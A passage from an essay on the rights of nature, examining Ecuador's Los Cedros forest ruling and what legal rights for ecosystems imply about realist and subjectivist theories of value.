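The Constitutional Court of Ecuador then took up the case. One question, Eco Jurisprudence Monitor explains, was whether the need to protect endangered species and their habitats could justify restricting mining regardless of an area's legal status. In *Case No. 1149-19-JP/20* (2021), the judges decided that it could. They relied on the precautionary principle, which requires the state to act against a risk of serious and irreversible harm even if scientists are uncertain about it. According to Common Dreams (2021), they described the state's duty as "a constitutional obligation derived from the intrinsic value of nature", and said that the risk in this case was not necessarily to human beings. They revoked the mining companies' government permissions.

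Two months earlier the same court had declared that mangrove ecosystems have rights, but it had not said how to apply such rights in particular cases (Verfassungsblog, 2021). In Los Cedros it set a threshold, the danger of extinction or of permanent damage to an ecosystem, and held that the government could not permit mining in the forest once that threshold was passed. This is not a complete rule for deciding which interests take priority, but it let the court decide the case without weighing a species of monkey against jobs.

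But the case was easier than Newman's. A local government supported protecting the forest, and the judges also found violations of human rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. The opposing interests were mainly commercial, and the mine did not yet exist. Nobody had to give up a home or a way of life to save the forest. The ruling shows that a court can put an ecosystem before some human interests, but it gives little guidance about a reserve where people would go hungry without hunting.

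The judgment has also been difficult to carry out. NYU's *El impacto de los derechos de la naturaleza* (2024), which assessed compliance with the court's orders, concludes that protecting the forest will require the government, scientists, civil society and international organizations to redouble their efforts.

### What a legal right shows about value

In July 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an advisory opinion on the climate emergency that supported, by four votes to three, recognizing nature as a holder of rights. A judge could believe that forests have value and still dissent, on the grounds that the American Convention on Human Rights defines a person as a human being and so gives the court no authority to recognize rights for nature.

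Supporting nature's legal rights does not commit anyone to a theory of value either. Companies can own property and bring lawsuits, but that doesn't mean they have feelings or matter for their own sake. Legislators gave them these powers because it was convenient. A legislature could give a river legal rights for the same reason, if that were the cheapest way to keep drinking water clean.

The Ecuadorian judges clearly meant more than this, since they appealed to the value of nature itself. But they also described the values in the constitution's preamble as the fundamental ones "of the Ecuadorian people", which a subjectivist can take as support. Ecuadorians approved the constitution in a referendum and could vote to replace it, so the legal rights of Los Cedros are certainly anthropogenic, though they are not anthropocentric, because the judges applied them to a risk that need not involve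 humans.

The same reasoning applies to human rights, though. People also wrote the constitution's ban on torture, but few would say that repealing it would make torture acceptable. Most of us think torture was already wrong before the ban. A realist can likewise say that nature had value before the law gave it rights, while a subjectivist can explain both the ban and nature's rights as expressions of what people value. That people created a legal right therefore doesn't show whether they also created the value it protects.

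The case has more bearing on Feinberg's objection that a lawyer cannot represent a thing without interests. In Los Cedros, the lawyers could appeal to the constitution's standard, which protects the existence of ecosystems and their life cycles, so they had something to argue for besides what their clients wanted. The standard works well when the choice is between a forest and a mine. It would be much less useful at Lake Veluwe, where the clear and murky states both have life cycles that sustain them, so a lawyer for the lake would not know which to defend.
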